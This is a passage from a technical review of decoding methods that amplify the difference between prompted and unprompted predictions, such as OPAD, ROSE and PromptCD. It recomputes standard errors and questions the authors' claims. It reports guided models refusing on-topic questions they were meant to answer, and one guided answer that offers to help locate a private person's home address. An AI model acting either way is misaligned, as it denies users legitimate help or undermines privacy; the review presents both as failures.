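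A strength of 5.6 is high compared with OPAD's usual 1.5 or 2, and some of Amulet's published examples look overdone. When Zhang and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to be as verbose as possible about avoiding travel scams, the response addressed "peripatetic individuals" and described keeping their information safe as an "incessant and unwavelmable" task. "Unwavelmable" isn't a word, and may come from improbable word fragments that the strong guidance promoted.

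In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues compared methods on 64 combinations of model, dataset and preference, using a reward model that scores instruction-following. Amulet had the highest score in 75% of them, Linear Alignment in 20% and principle prompting in 2%. The gains varied a lot by model. Compared with prompting, Amulet raised the average score for "creative" from 0.34 to 0.56 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but lowered the score for "verbose" from 0.32 to 0.30 on Qwen2-7B-Instruct. The theory predicts this kind of variation when the same strength is used for models that differ in how well they already follow the prompt.

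### Which differences are real

Linear Alignment differs most clearly from the other methods at positions where the principle hardly changes the prediction. Suppose that later in the answer the same three words have unprompted probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and the principle changes them only to 0.69, 0.21 and 0.10. The table compares the probability of "Ah" at this position with its probability in the original example.

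| Method | "Ah" where the principle matters | "Ah" where it hardly matters |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| OPAD, β = 1, or Context Steering, λ = 1 | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| Context Steering, λ = 3 | 0.92 | 0.24 |
| Amulet, 60 iterations | 0.98 | 0.26 |
| Linear Alignment, step of 1 from the prompted prediction | 0.70 | 0.47 |

OPAD, Context Steering and Amulet multiply the log ratios by a constant, so a small effect stays fairly small. Linear Alignment divides by the length of the difference, so its steps are the same size everywhere. In the second column, this equals a strength of about 21. A shift of one percentage point more than doubles the probability of "Ah", though the shift might reflect only the extra text in the prompt. The published algorithm is therefore vulnerable to very small changes as well as to the large ones that worry Zhu and colleagues.

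With a real vocabulary, the length also depends heavily on tokens the model would almost never choose. If 32,000 logits each differ by 0.5 between the two runs, the length is about 89, even if most of those tokens have negligible probabilities. Adding the same number to every logit in one run would also change the length, although it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. The same step size can therefore guide one model strongly and another weakly.

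The other differences are mostly in the settings. With the same prompts and equivalent values of β and λ, OPAD and Context Steering are the same method, apart from OPAD's puzzling extra term for the previous token. Comparing either with Amulet would mainly show whether a strength of 5.6 works better than the other method's strength. Amulet's four settings jointly determine that strength, which a developer could tune directly. Zhang and colleagues' results are therefore better evidence for strong guidance on the preferences they tested than for online learning.

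Like the other methods, Linear Alignment cannot correct a prompt that steers the model in the wrong direction. Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, argue that putting complex tastes into words is demanding and imprecise, and they list OPAD and Amulet among the methods that rely on it. Their alternative generates a pool of answers, shows the user a few pairs and uses the user's choices to find the most suitable answer. This method needs no written principle, but it takes up the user's time and can only select from answers the model has already produced.

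## Experiments by the authors of principle-guided decoding

To test OPAD, Zhu and colleagues generated answers to the same questions with OPAD and with a rival method, then had GPT-4 Turbo judge which answer was better or whether they tied. Most of the tests used Vicuna-7B-v1.5 and Mistral-7B-Instruct, with greedy decoding and 400 randomly chosen questions from each of four datasets.

Two of the datasets, HH-RLHF and a collection of online posts to summarise, are about general quality, and β was 1 for both. The HH-RLHF principle is a paragraph of five instructions: avoid factual errors, refuse dangerous requests and explain why, keep trying if the user's problem is still unsolved, stay on topic, and add background information. It comes word for word from *Linear Alignment* by Gao, Ge and colleagues (2024), who condensed it from GPT-4's suggestions about what people generally prefer.

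The other two datasets concern the manner of a response, and the experiments used β = 2 for both. DSP (Domain-Specific Preference) has four roles: a researcher, a corporate manager, a talk-show host and "a poet with infectious charm". P-Soups has eight styles, including concise, sarcastic and "in a sassy manner".

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Everyone Deserves A Reward*, built DSP without human judgements. They had ChatGPT answer 13,000 everyday instructions in each of the four roles and assumed that people in each field would prefer the matching answers. Some answers barely reflect the role. When asked for a ten-word sentence beginning "I love", ChatGPT in the academic role wrote about exploring new places with friends, and in the business role it wrote about spending time with family. Zhu and colleagues did not compare OPAD's answers with ChatGPT's. They could have tested directly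 whether guidance should help by using ChatGPT's answers as a rough target and checking whether the average log ratio exceeded the average KL divergence.

### OPAD against principle prompting

The most important comparison is with principle prompting, which takes almost no extra compute. The lead in this table is OPAD's win rate minus its lose rate, in percentage points.

| Questions | Model | Win / lose (%) | Lead | Lead in standard errors |
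|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Vicuna | 35.8 / 23.5 | 12.3 | 3.2 |
| HH-RLHF | Mistral | 38.3 / 22.3 | 16.0 | 4.2 |
| Summaries | Vicuna | 34.8 / 26.3 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| Summaries | Mistral | 38.8 / 31.0 | 7.8 | 1.9 |
| DSP roles | Vicuna | 55.5 / 7.3 | 48.2 | 15.3 |
| DSP roles | Mistral | 46.8 / 17.3 | 29.5 | 7.9 |
| P-Soups styles | Vicuna | 39.3 / 20.8 | 18.5 | 4.9 |
| P-Soups styles | Mistral | 34.3 / 23.8 | 10.5 | 2.8 |

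Zhu and colleagues report no standard errors, but the win and lose rates are enough to calculate them. With a win rate *w*, a lose rate *l* and *n* questions, the standard error of the lead is

√( (w + l − (w − l)²) / n ).

For HH-RLHF on Vicuna, the standard error is √((0.593 − 0.015)/400), or about 3.8 points, so the lead of 12.3 points is a little over three standard errors. A lead of less than two standard errors could easily be due to chance. OPAD's lead over principle prompting was at least two standard errors in seven of the eight comparisons and just under two in the eighth.

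Both methods answer the same questions, so they can be compared question by question, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends to reduce the error. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates noise due to the choice of questions from noise in the models' answers. Greedy decoding removes nearly all the noise in the answers, leaving mainly noise from the choice of questions and any inconsistency in the judge.

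These standard errors may still be too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60% below their true size. If that were true here, the lead on HH-RLHF with Vicuna would shrink to between 1.3 and 1.9 standard errors, which is too small to be convincing. The lead on DSP with the same model would still be more than six standard errors.

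Comparisons with answers written without any principle suggest why DSP gave the largest gains. On DSP with Vicuna, OPAD's lead was 58.7 points over those answers and 48.2 points over principle prompting. Subtracting leads from separate comparisons is inexact, but the role in the prompt seems to have had little effect by itself. For summaries the two leads were 31.3 and 8.5 points, so the prompt alone seems to have produced most of the improvement. This fits the exact condition for a single token, under which guidance helps when the prompt has moved the model's prediction in the right direction but not far enough.

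The HH-RLHF result fits Proposition 1 less well. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset may not meet their condition that the unprompted model fits the target poorly, yet OPAD still beat principle prompting on it.

### What the judge rewarded

For HH-RLHF, the judge's instructions restate the principle almost point by point. Zhu and colleagues ask the judge to pick the more helpful answer, one that should be free of factual errors, decline dangerous requests with an explanation, keep trying to solve the user's problem, stay on topic and add background information. For DSP they ask only which answer better fits the role. For P-Soups the answer also has to address the request well. This judge can measure whether OPAD follows the principle more closely, but not whether people would like the result better.

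Gao and colleagues used the same HH-RLHF principle with a more general test, asking which answer followed the user's instructions better and was more helpful. They judged every pair twice, swapping the order of the answers, because language-model judges can favour one position. They also had three people vote on the same pairs. Linear Alignment's win rates differed by at most four points between GPT-4 and the human votes, although the rates of ties and losses differed by up to seven. Zhu and colleagues tell their judge to ignore position but report neither a swap nor a human evaluation. They also ask the judge to give its verdict before writing out its reasons.

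The sample answers suggest what the judge may have been rewarding. In one HH-RLHF conversation, a user asks for the home phone number or email address of Mortimer Zuckerman, a property developer. With principle prompting, the model declines in three sentences, mentions privacy and offers to help with other questions. With OPAD, the answer is about three times as long. The model declines because of "potential security concerns", a phrase from the principle, then gives a short biography under the label "Background information", which also echoes the principle. It ends by inviting the user to supply any details that might help locate Zuckerman's home address.

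Zhu and colleagues present this as an example of better compliance. In a sense it is, since the principle says to keep trying to resolve the user's issue. But the final offer undercuts the refusal, and few people would consider this the safer answer.

The role-play answers echo their principles too. OPAD's answer for the researcher role, about designing a chatbot for air travellers, opens with "As an experienced researcher", the principle's description of the role. The talk-show answer contains "I'm your hilarious and witty host", where the principle has "humorous and witty". The Bayesian interpretation of guidance predicts this, because such phrases make it easier to infer which instruction was in the prompt. Announcing the role is also an easy way to satisfy a judge who is checking for it.

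In OPAD's answer, the talk-show host explains the basic rules of rock-paper-scissors correctly but invents a rule about what the winner may do in the next round. The judge's instructions for DSP don't mention accuracy, so this mistake may not have counted against OPAD. The answer from principle prompting is worse because it keeps repeating one sentence about hand gestures and leaves out which gesture beats which.

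Both principle-prompted answers that Zhu and colleagues print for DSP fall into repetition like this, a common failure of greedy decoding. Some of OPAD's wins may therefore come from breaking a loop and have little to do with the principle. Ordinary sampling might have done the same with less computation. Two selected examples can't show how often this happened, and Zhu and colleagues give no count.

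Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that strict adherence to a principle can make answers formulaic or rigid, and they leave the balance between adherence and flexibility to future work. Their automatic measurements show no obvious loss of variety. On HH-RLHF with Mistral, the score for distinct word pairs was 0.54 for OPAD and 0.53 for principle prompting. OPAD's text was also the most predictable of all the methods' when scored with GPT-2, with a perplexity of 12.5 against 14.4 for principle prompting. They take low perplexity as a sign of fluency, but clichés are predictable too. Neither measurement would do much to detect a repeated formula, such as every researcher's answer beginning with a statement that the speaker is a researcher.

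### OPAD against stronger methods

Zhu and colleagues also compared OPAD with two training methods, PPO (the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm in RLHF) and DPO. The other three methods they compared it with don't change the model's weights: best-of-N sampling with sixteen answers (best-of-16), Linear Alignment, and an adaptation of self-contrastive decoding, which *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced to stop models from refusing harmless requests. The table shows OPAD's win and lose rates against each method.

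| Opponent | HH-RLHF, Vicuna | HH-RLHF, Mistral | Summaries, Vicuna | Summaries, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 25.3 / 36.3 | 30.0 / 26.3 | 25.5 / 24.0 | 29.3 / 36.3 |
| PPO | 35.8 / 42.3 | 26.3 / 20.3 | 39.8 / 26.2 | 32.3 / 19.3 |
| DPO | 37.0 / 36.8 | 22.0 / 16.8 | 40.5 / 19.8 | 35.8 / 20.3 |
| Linear Alignment | 30.8 / 29.7 | 25.3 / 25.3 | 37.3 / 28.0 | 36.0 / 26.7 |
| Self-contrastive decoding | 39.8 / 27.0 | 22.0 / 18.5 | 33.0 / 25.8 | 33.0 / 31.5 |

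Seven of these twenty results favour OPAD by more than two standard errors, and one, on HH-RLHF with Vicuna, favours best-of-16 by nearly three. The other twelve are inconclusive, including the apparent loss to PPO, which is about one and a half standard errors. Zhu and colleagues describe OPAD's performance as "competitive or superior", which is fair on these tests. Best-of-16 had the advantage of a reward model trained on preference data from both tasks.

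OPAD's wins over PPO and DPO are clearest for summaries, but the judge's preferences there conflict with the only comparison to human writing. That comparison uses ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. With Mistral, DPO scored 0.27, while OPAD and principle prompting both scored 0.18. Yet the judge preferred OPAD's summary on 35.8% of posts and DPO's on 20.3%. Word overlap is a crude measure of quality, and DPO's higher score is unsurprising because DPO trains on human choices between summaries. Still, the conflict is a reason not to assume people would share this judge's preferences.

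Results against trained models also differ between papers. In Gao and colleagues' tests on HH-RLHF with Vicuna, Linear Alignment beat PPO by 36% to 26% and DPO by 39% to 22%. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, OPAD trailed PPO and only drew with DPO, even though it was level with Linear Alignment. The trained models may have been better in the later experiments, or the two judges may have applied different criteria.

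The comparison with self-contrastive decoding is the best test of OPAD's own formula, because both methods amplify the same difference. On roles and styles, OPAD won on the DSP dataset by 38.2% to 30.5% when using Vicuna and by 38.3% to 33.8% when using Mistral. On P-Soups, the methods were about even when using Vicuna (33.8% to 34.0%), and OPAD had its one large win when using Mistral (52.3% to 23.8%). Across all four datasets, OPAD's lead exceeds two standard errors in only two of the eight comparisons. Zhu and colleagues' claim that OPAD "substantially outperforms all the baselines" on these personal preferences is therefore too strong. Much of the benefit seems to come from amplifying the difference at all, and the exact formula seems to matter less.

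Zhu and colleagues don't say what strength they used for self-contrastive decoding, and they did not include classifier-free guidance, whose rule for the current token is identical to OPAD's. OPAD also has a term for the previous token, which should have no effect according to the published equations. Comparing OPAD with classifier-free guidance tuned on the same questions would have shown whether this term adds anything. The prompting baseline could also have been stronger, since they report no attempt to reword or repeat a principle that the model was ignoring.

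The results for P-Soups on Mistral probably contain a copying error, because OPAD has exactly the same rates, 37.5% wins and 32.0% losses, against Linear Alignment and against prompting with five worked examples.

### Larger and newer models

Zhu and colleagues replaced GPT-4 Turbo with the cheaper Llama-3-70B-Instruct for tests on other models. The table gives OPAD's win and lose rates against principle prompting.

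| Model | DSP roles | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 30.3 / 22.8 | 32.5 / 24.8 |
| Vicuna-7B | 56.0 / 7.5 | 43.5 / 27.5 |
| Vicuna-13B | 46.5 / 15.3 | 46.8 / 25.3 |
| Vicuna-33B | 39.5 / 12.5 | 35.5 / 27.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 40.8 / 12.0 | 29.8 / 14.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.5 / 11.0 | 20.0 / 7.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 35.0 / 15.0 | 19.5 / 16.5 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that OPAD works best on medium-sized models. They think small models lack the ability to respond well, while large ones already follow the principle. The Vicuna results on DSP partly support this. OPAD's lead drops from 48.5 points at 7B to 31.2 at 13B, which is more than chance would explain. The further drop to 27.0 at 33B could be due to chance.

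The evidence about small models is weaker because it rests on Pythia-2.8B, a pretrained model without the assistant training that Vicuna had. Its poor result may therefore have little to do with size. OPAD led by 28.8 points on DSP with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which is less than half as big. A basic ability to follow instructions seems to matter more than the number of parameters.

On HH-RLHF with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, OPAD led principle prompting by 3.0 points, or one standard error. Its lead over answers without any principle was about as small (16.5% to 13.3%). Neither the principle nor its amplification made a detectable difference, presumably because Llama's developers had already trained it to be helpful and safe. With the same model on DSP, OPAD led by 20 points, or nearly six standard errors. So amplifying a general principle did little for a well-trained 8-billion-parameter model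 from 2024, but amplifying a role still helped. All the models here date from 2023 or 2024 and the largest has 33 billion parameters, so the results are a poor guide to how much OPAD could improve current large models.

Vicuna-7B appears in both sets of tests, so the two judges can be compared. Their results for OPAD against principle prompting on DSP are almost identical. On HH-RLHF, though, OPAD's lead over prompting with five worked examples was 7.5 points with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and 29.3 with Llama. That difference is too large to come from the choice of questions. OPAD was ahead under both judges, but the size of a lead depends heavily on which model is judging.

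### How much guidance is too much

Zhu and colleagues tried three strengths on DSP. The result for β = 2 matches their main result for Vicuna against principle prompting, so the other two results presumably come from the same comparison.

| β | γ | Win | Tie | Lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 55.5% | 37.2% | 7.3% |
| 1 | 2 | 57.0% | 24.2% | 18.8% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 39.0% | 12.2% | 48.8% |

Going from β = 2 to β = 1 barely increased the wins but more than doubled the losses. At β = 0.5, OPAD did worse than putting the role in the prompt, by about two standard errors. This is the pattern to expect when guidance overshoots its target. Since the judge assessed only fidelity to the role, too much guidance evidently made the role-play itself worse, not just other qualities such as accuracy.

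The useful range is fairly narrow, then, and Zhu and colleagues left most of it untested. They tried no setting gentler than β = 2, though one might have cut the losses further, and they report no such test for HH-RLHF, where they used β = 1. They also don't mention choosing β on a separate set of questions. If they chose it on the questions used for the main comparison, the results for DSP look slightly better than they should, though with a lead of 48 points this can't matter much.

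### Cost

OPAD roughly doubled the time per token, from 0.037 to 0.073 seconds on Vicuna and from 0.038 to 0.074 on Mistral. A 200-token answer from Vicuna would take about 15 seconds instead of 7. Peak memory hardly changed, since both runs use the same copy of the model.

Most of this delay is avoidable. Linear Alignment needs the same two predictions, and Gao and colleagues computed them in one batch on a single GPU. Vicuna's speed fell only from 46 to 42.4 tokens per second, and memory use rose by about 9%. A GPU serving one user has spare capacity for the second prediction, but a busy server doesn't. There, OPAD would still use about twice the computation of principle prompting, though far less than best-of-16, which generates sixteen complete answers.

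## Experiments that change the comparison prompt or the strength

Zhu and colleagues always subtracted the prediction made without a principle, and they varied the strength on only one dataset. Other groups have changed the comparison prompt, which produces the prediction to subtract, or tried a wider range of strengths. These groups define strength differently, but most of their definitions can be converted to γ, where plain prompting is 1 and OPAD's two main settings are 1.5 and 2.

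### Early tests of classifier-free guidance

Sanchez and colleagues ran nine standard benchmarks on fifteen pretrained models at γ = 1.5. On Lambada, which asks for the last word of a passage, LLaMA-7B's accuracy rose from 73.6% to 81.3%, above the 77.9% of the much larger PaLM-540B. The gains were less consistent across benchmarks than Sanchez and colleagues report. They list only ARC-challenge and WinoGrande as exceptions. WinoGrande scores fell for all fifteen models, but all four LLaMA models also got worse on BoolQ and TriviaQA. Guidance in these tests strengthened the influence of the whole question, so the results provide little evidence about steering toward written principles.

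Too much guidance made longer answers less accurate. When two larger models solved arithmetic problems step by step, mild guidance raised accuracy and led more solutions to end in a readable answer. With strong guidance the answers stayed readable, but more of them were wrong. Results on programming problems were similar. CodeGen-350M, a small code model, solved 11.0% of problems in one attempt without guidance, 11.8% at γ = 1.1 and 8.6% at γ = 2. With a hundred attempts per problem, every level of guidance lowered the success rate, probably because the attempts became more alike.

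The experiment closest to steering by written principles used GPT4All and human judges. GPT4All's default system prompt, a fixed instruction placed before the user's question, asks for "an appropriate response". Sanchez and colleagues replaced "appropriate" with a word such as "sad" and used the default as the comparison prompt, which they call a negative prompt although it asks for nothing bad. The two prompts were otherwise identical, so comparing them isolated the effect of the changed word.

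In a blind comparison, 71 people cast 611 votes on answers with and without guidance, at guidance strengths (γ) from 1 to 6. At γ = 3, 75% of votes favoured the guided answer for following the system prompt, and 52% favoured it for relevance to the user's question. Relevance began to decline at γ = 4. If the votes were spread evenly, each strength received about 100, so the 75% has a standard error of about four percentage points. The preference for guidance is therefore convincing, but the strength at which it peaks is less certain.

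### Subtracting the default assistant prompt

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, applied the same idea to five newer open models. Their rule is

logit = logit_c + α · (logit_c − logit_d),

where *d* is a default prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant". This is guidance with γ = 1 + α. They reason that training has given the models a strong tendency to be helpful and articulate, which resists instructions to behave otherwise.

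One of their tests was IFEval, in which a program checks whether answers follow instructions on things like length and format. In another, OffTopicEval, the model is instructed to serve one domain and refuse all other requests. For example, a medical assistant should decline to explain quantum mechanics. The table gives percentages at γ = 1, 2 and 3.

| Model | IFEval instructions obeyed | On-topic questions accepted | Off-topic questions refused |
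|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 63.8 / 65.0 / 60.3 | 53.3 / 36.5 / 25.1 | 65.5 / 76.2 / 86.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 66.9 / 68.0 / 61.0 | 88.8 / 83.8 / 75.0 | 33.1 / 46.5 / 59.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 68.3 / 70.4 / 65.6 | 90.4 / 79.9 / 73.1 | 51.9 / 61.3 / 78.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.8 / 80.3 / 76.7 | 98.9 / 72.5 / 43.9 | 17.9 / 60.6 / 80.7 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 78.9 / 81.5 / 73.9 | 80.3 / 66.0 / 61.0 | 50.3 / 75.5 / 77.2 |

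Compared with plain prompting on IFEval, γ = 2 raised the scores of all five models and γ = 3 lowered the scores of four. Dong and colleagues report an average gain of 5.2 points at γ = 2, but the average calculated from their printed scores is 3.1, and Llama accounted for more than half of the total gain.

The refusal results also differ from their description. Acceptance of on-topic questions fell in all five models as the strength rose, although they write that the models kept accepting these questions. At γ = 3, Llama refused more than half of the questions it was supposed to answer. The instruction to refuse some questions seems to have made the model more likely to refuse any question, and guidance amplified this tendency along with the distinction between topics.

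Guidance had its largest effect on role-play that conflicts with training. When the prompt told Qwen-2.5-14B to act as a student who struggles with mathematics, it still solved 91% of the problems. It solved 31.5% at γ = 2 and 11% at γ = 3. The benchmark treats a lower score as better in this role, but a weak student would still get some problems right. Because the benchmark has no target score, it cannot show whether guidance lowered the score too far. When the same model played a strong student, its score fell from 92.5% at γ = 1 to 75.5% at γ = 3, which is plainly a failure.

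One test has a target reading level because the model imitates a writer of a given age. With plain prompting, the model missed that level by 3.4 school grades on average. Guidance reduced the error to 2.1 grades at γ = 2 and 1.8 at γ = 3, so the stronger setting worked better in this test.

Dong and colleagues also tested several wordings of the IFEval system prompts on Qwen-2.5-7B. With plain prompting, the score ranged from 56.8% to 63.8% depending on the wording. With guidance at γ = 2, the range was 65.0% to 68.6%. Guidance added 1.2 points to the wording that had scored highest with plain prompting and nearly twelve to the one that had scored lowest, which now scored highest. A comparison that tries only one wording of the principle can therefore make the benefit of guidance look negligible or large.

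### What an opposite instruction adds

The comparison prompt can also ask for the opposite of the principle. The log ratio then has two parts:

log π_c − log π_opp = (log π_c − log π_0) + (log π_0 − log π_opp).

The first bracket is OPAD's reward. The second measures how much the opposite instruction lowers a token's probability. Suppose the opposite instruction in the poet example is to answer like a dry encyclopedia, and it gives "The", "Ah" and "It" probabilities of 0.80, 0.05 and 0.15. At γ = 2, subtracting this prediction raises "Ah" to 0.89, compared with 0.64 when the program subtracts the unprompted one. The encyclopedia instruction made "It" more likely, so "It" falls to 0.02 even though the poet instruction had no effect on it.

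Using an opposite prompt also cancels the effects the two prompts share. Adding any system prompt may make a model more formal or more likely to mention its role, and subtracting an unprompted prediction amplifies those side effects. If both prompts describe a medical assistant and differ only in whether it should answer off-topic questions, most of the side effects cancel. The Bayesian interpretation is also simpler, because the ratio π_c/π_opp measures how much a token changes the odds that the model received the principle rather than its opposite, and we don't have to assume that the unprompted prediction averages over all possible principles.

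But the opposite prompt has its own side effects. The opposite of "be concise" might be "be long-winded" or "include irrelevant details", and each changes the answer somewhat differently. An extreme opposite can also make the model assign very low probabilities to ordinary words, which makes their ratios very large.

Dong and colleagues tested this on the refusal task by subtracting the model's predictions under a prompt for an "overly helpful assistant" that answers everything regardless of its role. At γ = 4, Llama refused 62.8% of off-topic questions and still accepted 96.2% of on-topic ones. With the default comparison prompt at γ = 2, it refused a similar share of off-topic questions (60.6%) but accepted only 72.5% of on-topic ones. This is good evidence that the opposite prompt removed much of the general wariness.

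The opposite prompt did not help with questions disguised to look on-topic. At those same two settings, Llama refused 4.8% of disguised questions with the opposite prompt and 15.4% with the default one. In the other four models, subtracting the opposite prompt at γ = 4 produced fewer refusals of disguised questions than plain prompting did. Dong and colleagues' own figures therefore contradict their claim that the opposite prompt works particularly well on such questions.

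### ROSE and the choice of what to subtract

Two years earlier, Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *ROSE Doesn't Do That*, had used opposite prompts to make models safer. They start from a widely used safety prompt that asks for helpful, respectful and honest answers, and write a reverse of it that asks for unhelpful, disrespectful and dishonest ones. ROSE then picks the token with the highest value of

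logit_c − α · logit_opp.

For α below 1, dividing by 1 − α turns this into ordinary guidance with γ = 1/(1 − α). The division does not change which token scores highest, so with greedy decoding, ROSE's α = 0.5 is the same as γ = 2, and α = 0.7 is the same as γ of about 3.3. At α = 1, the score is just the raw log ratio, which Li and colleagues found unreliable. Above 1, the weights on the two predictions add up to a negative number, which Dekoninck and colleagues consider meaningless. In ROSE's tests on Alpaca-7B, safety scores rose as α increased to 0.7 and were lower at 1.1.

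Zhong and colleagues also used two multiple-choice safety tests to compare several choices of what to subtract, again with Alpaca-7B. They made one comparison prompt by having ChatGPT fill the safety prompt with random words, so that it described a pineapple-scented juggler.

| Comparison prompt | CValues | SafetyBench, Chinese | SafetyBench, English | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None subtracted (plain prompting) | 68.8 | 56.4 | 60.2 | 61.8 |
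| No instruction | 71.4 | 53.6 | 55.1 | 60.0 |
| Random words | 71.7 | 56.4 | 59.6 | 62.6 |
| Key words replaced by opposites | 72.1 | 57.0 | 60.2 | 63.1 |
| Fluent opposite | 72.5 | 57.6 | 60.7 | 63.6 |

Subtracting the juggler prompt, which is unrelated to safety, worked better than subtracting no instruction and gave about 70% of the fluent opposite's advantage. This is probably because the juggler prompt has the same length and layout as the safety prompt, so the contrast cancels the effects of simply having a long instruction at the start. Much of the benefit of an opposite prompt may therefore come from matching the principle's form, and a smaller part from opposing its content.

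The content of the reverse prompt does matter, though. Zhong and colleagues found that the more a prompt lowered safety when used alone, the more ROSE gained from subtracting it. The gains were smaller in models with more safety training. On CValues, ROSE improved Alpaca-7B by 3.7 points but Qwen-chat-7B, which already scored 89%, by less than 0.1. ROSE also raised Alpaca's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, from 37.3% to 43.2%. The reverse prompt asks for unhelpful answers as well as unsafe ones, which makes this gain less surprising.

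### Adversarial Contrastive Decoding

Writing a good opposite prompt takes some guesswork. In *Adversarial Contrastive Decoding*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) replaced both prompts with lists of numbers that the model reads in place of words. They trained one list to make the model refuse harmful requests and the other to make it comply. The model's weights stay fixed, but the method now needs training, which uses 600 example answers and takes less than three minutes per model.

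They tested seven models on harmful requests from five benchmarks and had ChatGPT judge whether each answer was harmless. All the contrast methods used α = 0.5, or γ = 2.

| Method | Average share of harmless answers |
|---|---|
| Hand-written safety prompt, no contrast | 71.4% |
| Safety prompt minus no instruction | 85.4% |
| Safety prompt minus hand-written opposite | 84.4% |
| Both prompts trained | 92.4% |

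Here, subtracting predictions made with the hand-written opposite instruction worked no better than subtracting predictions made with no instruction. The one-point difference is about what chance would produce with 3,500 answers per method. This conflicts with the ROSE results, where using no instruction was clearly worse, but the two experiments measured different things. Using no instruction hurt Alpaca on SafetyBench, where a model has to recognise the safest option in a list. Refusing a dangerous request takes less discrimination, and a model can score well just by becoming more cautious in general.

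Further tests on two models without safety training show how much each prompt contributes. When the program started from a prediction made with no instruction and subtracted the one made with the trained harmful prompt, only about 17% of answers were harmless, so the subtraction did not replace an instruction to behave well. With the trained safety prompt in place, what the program subtracted hardly mattered for the model based on Llama 3. For the model based on Llama 2, subtracting the prediction made with the trained harmful prompt, rather than the one made with no instruction, raised the share of harmless answers on one benchmark from 68% to 95%.

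A method that damages the text can also score well on harmlessness, because nonsense is harmless. Zhao and colleagues therefore checked general helpfulness on three models. Two models' win rates against an older OpenAI model held steady, while Guanaco-7B's fell from 92% to 85%. The test had only 100 questions, so that drop could be noise. Safety rose and then fell as they increased α. They recommend an α of 0.4 or 0.5, which corresponds to γ between 1.7 and 2.

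### PromptCD

*PromptCD* (Bi, Ge and colleagues, 2026) applies the contrast to helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, with a pair of opposing prompts for each. It uses ROSE's formula and adds the plausibility cut-off from contrastive decoding, which it applies to the probabilities under the positive prompt. Most of the experiments use α = 0.5, equivalent to γ = 2.

They motivate the method with cases where a prompt almost works. In one, Llama-2-7B-Chat is told, falsely, that the official language of France is English and must name the official language of a Frenchman's country. Adding the false statement and an instruction to rely on it raised the logit of "English" from 12.2 to 17.1 and lowered that of "French" from 19.3 to 17.6. This cut the lead of "French" from 7.1 to 0.5. Guidance that subtracts the prediction made without this addition would put "English" ahead at any γ above about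 1.08, so very mild guidance is enough when a prompt falls this little short.

The helpfulness tests use questions like this one and count an answer as helpful if it agrees with the supplied text. Averaged over four models and three datasets, PromptCD's answers agreed with the text about 23 percentage points more often than answers given without a special instruction. Its average gain over the better of two existing prompts in each case was about 3 points, with results ranging from a loss of 1.7 to a gain of 12.8. Prompting alone therefore accounts for most of the improvement. PromptCD did more to suppress answers from memory. On the Natural Questions dataset, the share of such answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat was 43.8% without an instruction, 15.4% with the better prompt and 6.4% with PromptCD.

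The harmlessness results look far more impressive but are harder to interpret. PromptCD raised the share of adversarial attacks that Llama-2-7B-Chat resisted from 40.6% to 96.7%, and the share that Mistral-7B resisted from 9.9% to 38.7%. Bi and colleagues did not test the positive safety prompt by itself, so it is unclear how much of these gains came from the contrast. The honesty experiments also lack a test of the positive prompt alone.

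Their tests of strength on Llama-2-7B-Chat show a peak for all three goals.

| α (equivalent γ) | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (1.25) | 77.3 | 39.6 | 83.3 |
| 0.5 (2) | 78.9 | 46.8 | 90.0 |
| 0.8 (5) | 70.5 | 44.9 | 85.3 |

Bi and colleagues also provide the clearest evidence for a plausibility cut-off. They measured the share of responses that contained either the answer from the text or the one from the model's memory; a response with neither is probably irrelevant or garbled. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the share was 78.9% with ordinary decoding, 77.8% with PromptCD, and 30.7% with PromptCD without the cut-off. Removing the cut-off from PromptCD lowered the share by between 27 and 42 points for the other three models. ROSE and Adversarial Contrastive Decoding use the same α with no cut-off, and their developers report no such drop, so the risk seems to depend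 on the prompts and the task. The cut-off takes almost no computation, so there is little reason to leave it out.

### SDA: letting a score set the strength

All these methods use one strength for every question. Xia and Deng (2025), in *SDA*, vary it according to how badly the model needs help. The model first answers the question, and GPT-4.1 gives the answer a score S of up to 100. The program converts the score into an amplification factor,

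a = 2 / (1 + e^(1 − 100/S)) − 1,

and generates a new answer with γ = 1 + 2a. A perfect score gives a = 0, which is plain prompting with the alignment instruction. A score of 80 gives γ = 1.25, a score of 50 gives 1.92 and a score of 20 gives 2.93. The strength never exceeds 3.

SDA also adjusts the temperature at every token, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the prompted and unprompted predictions. To calculate it, the program averages the two distributions, measures the KL divergence of each from that average, and takes the mean of the two results. Unlike KL divergence, it is symmetric and cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69. The temperature is

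T = 0.6 · 0.5^(JS/0.01), but never below 0.2.

A divergence of 0.01 therefore halves the temperature, and anything above 0.016 lowers it to the minimum. In the poet example, the instruction has only a moderate effect, but the divergence of 0.025 is still enough to reach the minimum. With a score of 50, guidance at the usual temperature of 0.6 would give "Ah" a probability of 0.75, and lowering the temperature to 0.2 raises it to 0.97. In practice, SDA almost always picks the top token wherever the instruction has a noticeable effect.

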